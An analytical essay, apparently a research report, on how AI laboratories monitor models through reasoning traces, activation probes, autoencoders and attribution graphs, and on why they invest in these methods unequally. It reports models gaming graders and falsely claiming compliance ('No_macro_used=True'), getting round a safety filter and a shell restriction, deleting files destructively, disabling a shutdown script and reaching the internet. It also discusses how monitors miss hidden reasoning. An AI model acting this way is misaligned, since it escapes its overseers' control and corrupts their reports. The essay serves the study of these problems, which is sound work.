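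In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had no permitted way to run shell commands, so it opened the application finder and ran them from there.

Anthropic presents these cases as evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't report how many transcripts the pipeline sampled, how many it flagged or how much misconduct it missed. The 1% threshold applies to each feature separately, so it could produce a lot of work for Claude. With 30 independent features, it would flag 26% of ordinary transcripts.

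The company sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline had found, but it never used the features as a training signal. Rewarding low activity in a deception feature could teach a model to deceive without activating that feature.

### Natural language autoencoders

A person or another model still has to interpret an active feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic used an early form of it, then called an activation oracle, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

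A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short explanation z. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

```
loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²,  where z = verbaliser(h)
```

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better reconstruction. The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first fine-tune both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The trained tools recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

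The reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 H100-hours. If compute rises in proportion to model size, the invented model would need about 4,300 H100-hours. A laboratory might not have to repeat the training for every checkpoint, since the tools seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully, however.

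Each of the tool's explanations is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a trace would take about 500 times as much arithmetic as writing the trace did. The researchers consider this impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so in some experiments they explained 50 tokens chosen at random from each response. In a blackmail test, this sample often missed the passage where Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested. If such a passage makes up 1% of a trace, 50 random tokens have only a 39% chance of including any of it.

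The explanations also contain false statements. When the researchers checked claims about the input text, broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable. They could not check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

Even so, natural language autoencoders helped in a version of Anthropic's auditing game. Agents using them could discover that a model was exploiting known flaws in its graders without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The result depended on the layer, since the text produced by natural language autoencoders trained on later layers did not mention the graders.

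### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool that is much cheaper to run, the Jacobian lens. It translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the method measures how a small change in the activations would alter the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J per layer, and the word scores are

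```
lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J · h ) )
```

W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final activations into scores for the next token.

Setting up the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the residual stream. For a model with N parameters and a residual stream of width d, n prompts of T tokens therefore need about

```
C ≈ 2 · N · T · d · n
```

*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis on LessWrong, reports 8.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The formula gives 9.3 × 10¹⁶. About 100 prompts were enough for that model. On the invented model, 100 prompts of 128 tokens would take 47 H100-hours.

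Setting up the lens could take much more compute than estimated. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports that a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters (17 billion active) took about an hour on eight H200s for only four prompts. At similar efficiency, the estimate for the invented model might be fifty times too low, but the lens would still take less than 1% of the compute needed for a transcoder.

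The table compares the tools on the invented model. Reprocessing a stored trace to recover its activations would add about 0.02 H100-hours in each case.

| Tool | Set-up (H100-hours) | Extra compute for a 100,000-token trace (H100-hours) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2, for 10 million labelled tokens | Almost none | Score for one chosen concern |
| Jacobian lens, 100 prompts | 47 | 0.00001 for 1,000 words at five layers | Single words |
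| Sparse autoencoder, one layer, 2.1 million features | 3,700, for 16 billion tokens | 0.004 | Active features |
| Natural language autoencoder | 4,300, without the initial fine-tuning | 0.006 for 50 tokens, 11 for all | Explanations in sentences |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1.35 million | 182 for one capped graph | Causal map for one output token |

The lens can only return single tokens, so it showed fragments such as "black" in a test where a model considered blackmail. An extended version handles longer words but needs a few hundred forward passes for each of them, and a version that produces phrases requires fine-tuning two more models.

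According to the review, the lens is more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. In a comment on the review, a reader reports testing a released lens as a detector of hidden hint-following in a 7-billion-parameter model. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-count method scored 0.690, a smaller margin than the reader had required in advance.

### When tiers make the same mistakes

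The worked example assumes that the recheck can clear nearly all the innocent runs that the monitor flagged. If the monitor and the recheck are both language models reading the same text, they may wrongly flag the same runs. If the recheck cleared only half of the false alarms, the experts would receive about 5,000 runs a week and their bill would rise from $35,000 to $3.1 million.

When a laboratory rechecks only what its trace monitor flags, misses that the two checks share do no additional harm, because anything the monitor missed is never rechecked. Shared misses matter when a laboratory runs both checks on everything and follows up whatever either one flags. Two checks that each miss 10% of the misconduct will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if their errors are identical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier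 are more independent than those of two classifiers. If the same is true of agents' misconduct, a laboratory should run a probe alongside its trace monitor, and the main drawback would be more false alarms.

A laboratory has to test the whole pipeline to find out how the errors combine. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of its monitoring rather than the full system.

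### Innocent-looking traces and random samples

A trace monitor can't flag reasoning that a trace doesn't show, and GPT-6 Astra's traces are sometimes empty. Tools that analyse a model's internals may catch some of these cases if they are used on every run, not just flagged ones. In one transcript, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True". A natural language autoencoder described reasoning about how to mislead a grader, none of which appeared in the model's written output.

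Internal evidence can be ambiguous too. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission into a script, the model planned to have the user add it at launch. The text didn't mention concealment, but features for secrecy and evasion were active. The verbaliser's explanations suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that this was wrong.

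Another remedy is to send a random sample of unflagged runs to the later tiers. This works for common problems. If the monitor misses a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of including it. Rechecking those runs would cost about $180, and people would need 500 hours to read them at ten minutes each.

Rare problems are far more expensive to find this way. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. At one in a million, a random sample would need 3 million transcripts for the same 95% chance of including one. Rechecking them would cost $180,000, and reading them would take 500,000 hours. The sample would help only if the recheck could recognise what the monitor had missed.

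### From a flagged run to a graph or a training document

No published pipeline appears to automatically generate a full attribution graph or run an influence query when a trace is flagged. The closest example is the investigation of Claude Opus 4.6's misreported tool output, where researchers got a possible explanation from a natural language autoencoder and then checked it with an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose this order as a general workflow, but in this investigation people chose the steps and studied a single example.

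When researchers have followed up such readings in the training data, they have so far used simpler searches than influence estimation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the transcripts studied, the language appeared in the autoencoder's explanations well before the model used it, as if the model was treating the user as a native speaker. The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic traced some unwanted actions to training data by searching for key phrases and commands. Influence estimation could be more useful where the responsible documents share no obvious wording with the behaviour.

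### Sorting incidents and predicting behaviour

The pipeline sorts incidents that have already happened and doesn't forecast new ones. It also gives experts a biased selection, because it passes on only suspicious runs. To learn what makes misconduct likely, experts also need comparable runs in which the model behaved well, and the pipeline discards most of those.

Anthropic made such a comparison for destructive actions, like deleting files without permission, in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Activity along directions for positive emotions was higher on average just before these actions than before harmless steps in similar transcripts. Strengthening those directions made destructive actions more likely. Measuring this activity might give a few steps' warning within a run, but it doesn't show which new kinds of task will lead to destructive behaviour.

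Features can also mislead a forecaster. When the researchers moderately strengthened a feature for unsafe code, the model searched less for credentials it shouldn't have, because it more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct and further strengthening reduced it. The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, so a rise in a feature's activity would not reliably predict how behaviour will change.

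A flagged incident can still lead to a forecast worth testing. In one training task, a bug left Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt was active as it did so. Anthropic noted that rewarding this solution might teach the model to ignore other restrictions, through an effect like emergent misalignment. A laboratory could write down which restrictions it expected the model to ignore, then train one copy with such episodes and another without them, and compare the two on new tasks.

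## Why do laboratories invest in the three methods so unequally?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not appear to publish how much they spend on each method, so the best evidence is their written priorities and the tools they report using on their own models. Their stated strategies differ much more than their practice. Anthropic wants to understand models from the inside, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer them, and OpenAI wants to keep reasoning traces readable. In practice, all three companies read traces and take simple measurements from activations, while full attribution graphs are rare and influence estimation hardly appears.

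### Anthropic's plan for a brain scan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wants a test like a medical scan, which a developer would use to check a model for problems such as deception or power-seeking, and then repeat after training the model to correct them. He argues that asking the model questions is a poor substitute because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers.

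Anthropic's stated goal is that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei made a more cautious bet that a reliable scan would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and AI progress, and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability.

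Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the features found might be 3% or less of the total. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected millions to exist. The main text of the essay proposes no similar programme for training data or reasoning traces.

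Anthropic's system cards from 2026 give some idea of which tools its researchers use to assess a particular model. For Claude Opus 4.6, they used an attribution graph to work out why the model had misreported a tool's output. For Claude Mythos Preview, they relied mostly on features from one layer, directions in the activations and explanations from natural language autoencoders. To trace unwanted actions to the training data, they searched for key phrases and commands instead of calculating influence. In these audits, the researchers used features routinely and a circuit to help answer one specific question. Two system cards can't establish a trend, however, and Anthropic continues to publish research on circuits.

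### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully. He hoped to identify most of the concepts a model was using most of the time, and to rely on other techniques for the rest.

In December 2025 his team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. The team now considers this a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. It learned more from tests on real tasks, including the disappointing tests with probes described earlier. The team still values autoencoders for finding things nobody was looking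 for, but it cut back its work on them because they "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

The team now starts with a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a real safety goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the trace, and uses complicated ones only if those fail. It aims to know within two weeks whether an approach is working. Training a transcoder for a frontier model would take up much of that time before the team could produce a graph. The team still recommends graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has a transcoder.

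*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The paper cites this as evidence for simple methods, since autoencoder features did no better than the plain direction.

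The second example relied on reasoning traces and used no model internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a command line and had been told that it would shut down before it could finish them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Studying the internals of a model this size required a lot of resources, so the researchers read the traces, which suggested that two instructions it couldn't follow together had confused Gemini. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The explanation drawn from the traces had correctly implied how Gemini would respond to the new prompt, which makes this a small case of prediction, though the researchers do not report writing down a forecast first.

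Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, using the considerable resources described earlier. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the tension between the release and the team's earlier decision to deprioritise fundamental research on such tools. It also advises people who want to trace circuits to consider transcoders with 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000, because the computing can otherwise become very expensive. In its official announcement, Google DeepMind said it hoped other researchers would use the tools to debug unexpected behaviour and audit agents. The release plausibly suited a large company that could pay for computing and storage but no longer wanted to spend its own researchers' time on this work.

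### OpenAI's reliance on readable traces

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's main interpretability strategy was keeping reasoning traces faithful, according to the website Frontier Voices. OpenAI does not supervise part of the model's reasoning, so that training doesn't reward the model for making that part look good. Pachocki called this approach "somewhat fragile". He said ChatGPT shows users a summary because feedback on the raw trace could create pressure to make it look good. Withholding traces also makes a model harder for competitors to copy, so it is difficult to tell how much each motive matters.

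The strategy had early experimental support. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, with only a simple prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking by the company's most advanced reasoning model at the time. An older model with no special training could therefore help supervise a stronger one, which makes trace reading easy to adopt.

By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal one that used tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also tests monitorability during training and before deployment. Reading traces is only one part of this monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a first layer of probes on the model's activations. Other models then review its reasoning and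 tool use, and investigative agents can examine the full transcript. OpenAI is best known for reading traces, but it now also monitors its models' activations on a very large scale, to flag suspicious activity rather than explain it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

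OpenAI went further in December, when Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. They want the criteria for crossing the first limit to focus on monitorability, because monitoring gets harder as models improve. If other companies accepted the proposal, every developer would have a commercial reason to keep its models monitorable, but also a reason to prefer an easy test of monitorability.

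OpenAI appears to have invested less in circuits. In November 2025 its researchers described language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. People could follow the resulting circuits for simple tasks without training a transcoder first, but the models were less capable for their size. The researchers also struggled to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, thousands of times fewer than the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model has. OpenAI got preliminary results using the method to explain ordinary models, which may be its most practical use.

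### The rule about graders

OpenAI's strategy depends on what the graders in reinforcement learning score, because rewarding or penalising the reasoning trace can teach a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI has therefore committed to not directly rewarding or penalising the traces of its frontier models. Its September guidelines include the same rule for automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Following the rule takes almost no computing, but the developer gives up a chance to correct bad reasoning when it sees it.

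The rule has been hard to follow. OpenAI built a system to detect violations and found that graders had seen traces during the training of several released models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company reports no clear loss of monitorability but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it has kept the policy. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of training.

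OpenAI asked for outside comments before publishing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about things a model rarely mentions. Suppose 0.1% of the graded traces mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its monitorability score.

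For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If seeing the trace changed 1% of the grader's decisions, the affected text would still amount to

```
10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁹ tokens
```

That is much more training than most published experiments on the subject used. OpenAI ran larger experiments and found little change, but it measured other properties of traces. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to suppress such remarks.

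Even in that case, a trace would probably reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out, but the developer would have lost early evidence about the model's goals. Such an accident could therefore damage forecasting more than detection.

Redwood Research also warns against relying too heavily on the rule. Indirect pressure from rewarding final answers, or habits a model picks up from training on an earlier model's output, might matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

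### Why influence estimation is hard to see

No developer seems to have explained why it says so little about influence estimation, so the reasons have to be inferred. The obvious one is that searching all the pretraining data takes about as much computing as training the model. But a laboratory that could train the invented model could also search a billion tokens of fine-tuning data, which would take only 670 H100-hours.

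For fine-tuning data, a more likely reason is that simpler methods often work. Anthropic found some of the examples behind Mythos Preview's unwanted actions with a phrase search, and TF-IDF did almost as well as gradient methods at choosing training data in Dagli and colleagues' experiment. A developer who suspects a dataset can also fine-tune another copy of the model without it and compare the two. The case for influence estimation is strongest when the responsible text doesn't resemble the behaviour, as in subliminal learning, because a developer would have no obvious reason to suspect the dataset.

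Influence estimation is also poorly suited to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that worries developers most, because influence is harder to estimate there. Many of the incidents of 2026 arose at this stage. OpenAI's September guidelines call for cleaning up the data used in it, but the Indian Express lists only AI agents, manual review and quality checks as ways to do so, and doesn't mention influence scores.

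In *Training Data Attribution*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2025) expect influence estimation to help developers with their own research, and identify developers' reluctance to disclose training data as a key obstacle to public access. That reluctance can't explain why a company wouldn't use the method internally, since it already has its data. The copyright risk might, because a company may prefer not to create records that a court could demand.

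Influence scores can also help a developer choose data for its next model. A developer with a method that did this well would have good reason to keep it secret from competitors, so laboratories may be investing more in influence estimation than their safety publications suggest. Work on choosing data could also draw researchers towards raising average performance and away from finding the causes of rare failures.

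### Price and speed

A single trace costs a fraction of a cent to read, which seems to explain why trace reading is so widespread. The total cost of monitoring can still be substantial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. That estimate includes the automated investigators and the activation classifiers, which check every token the model writes.

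If monitoring adds 20% to inference compute, it would use as much compute as the hypothetical model's transcoder after 6.75 million H100-hours of inference. Ten thousand chips would reach that total in four weeks. OpenAI is evidently willing to spend as much on monitoring as transcoders would cost, so the cost of compute alone can't explain its priorities.

Speed better explains the unequal investment. In September 2026, a model exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings during training and reached the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. An expert would need hours to interpret one attribution graph, and an influence query would not help anyone decide whether to stop the run. OpenAI had recently let its agents break into Hugging Face, so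 it understandably prioritised fast alerts.

A fast alert, however, doesn't tell the developer what to change in training. If the cause remains, the behaviour may keep recurring, including in new forms that the monitor might miss.

### How long each method will remain useful

Trace reading may not last. OpenAI has acknowledged since March 2026 that monitorability could break down, and its results with GPT-6 Astra already show some decline. This is the best argument for Anthropic's priority. A model must use its activations to do anything, so they remain available as evidence even if it stops writing down its reasoning. OpenAI's use of activation probes may be partly a hedge against less readable traces, although it has not given that as the reason.

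The counterargument is that activations are of little use until someone can interpret them reliably, and a method developed in the 2030s won't help with the models of 2026. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for the pipeline it used on Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't judge how close the company is to its goal for 2027.

Both Amodei and Nanda's team believe that very powerful AI may arrive soon, but they draw opposite conclusions. Amodei thinks the ambitious programme needs more people and money to finish in time, and he supports export controls on chips partly because they might give it another year or two. Nanda's team thinks researchers should use whatever already works on problems they can measure. They disagree mainly about whether more investment would produce a reliable way to scan models soon enough, and the results so far don't settle that.

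### Different ideas of success

Amodei complains that developers cannot "meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour while models remain opaque, but his target for 2027 is to detect problems. OpenAI judges its system by whether it raises the right alerts in time, and when it wanted to forecast Astra's behaviour in real work, it replayed old tasks with the new model. Google DeepMind's team accepts any task with clear feedback, including a test of whether an explanation correctly predicts something new. None of them has made forecasting generalisation the main target, which may explain why methods that can detect problems attract more support than experiments comparing how well the methods forecast.

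Some researchers think Google DeepMind's measure of success is too narrow. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have struggled under a rule that favoured work likely to be useful within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability researchers have to develop their own tools, and their work is then compared with methods that don't have this overhead. Work that does well in the comparison survives, but it may not be the work that produced the most understanding.

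Nanda's team concedes part of this. Its members disagree about how much undirected research to do, and they think some of the field should continue with it. But they believe researchers are already drawn to such work more than its results justify, and they admit that they are biased towards elaborate techniques themselves. They would welcome a complicated method that beat the simple ones on an important task. That test is fair for a finished tool but harsh for research that might need several more years to compete.

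### Expertise and commercial value

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, began systematic work on interpretability at Google and continued it at OpenAI. When he and Amodei left to start Anthropic, they made it central to the new company's plans. Anthropic therefore had the people and software for circuit analysis before anyone knew whether it would work on large models. One critic, commenting on Google DeepMind's change of direction, blamed the long dominance of this approach on the community's deference to Olah. A kinder explanation is that companies tend to invest in what their researchers do unusually well, and Google DeepMind's team advises its own staff to work on what they do unusually well. Since November 2026, OpenAI has been getting some of this expertise from Goodfire, whose researchers analyse model internals during OpenAI's training runs.

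Anthropic has also stated a commercial motive. Amodei wrote that the company would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations of decisions. His example was mortgage assessments, where the law can require an explanation. He also presented this commercial advantage as a reason for competitors to invest. Fortune (2026) makes the broader point that many of Anthropic's safety measures have also made its models more reliable and controllable, which businesses want.

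Interpretability does not yet seem to have many commercial uses. An attribution graph that takes an expert hours to read, and leaves part of the computation unexplained, would be a weak basis for telling someone why a bank refused them a mortgage. The commercial uses described so far are closer to Anthropic's probes for dangerous conversations, which made its safety filters much cheaper to run. Such savings give companies a reason to pay for simple measurements of activations, but not for tracing whole circuits.
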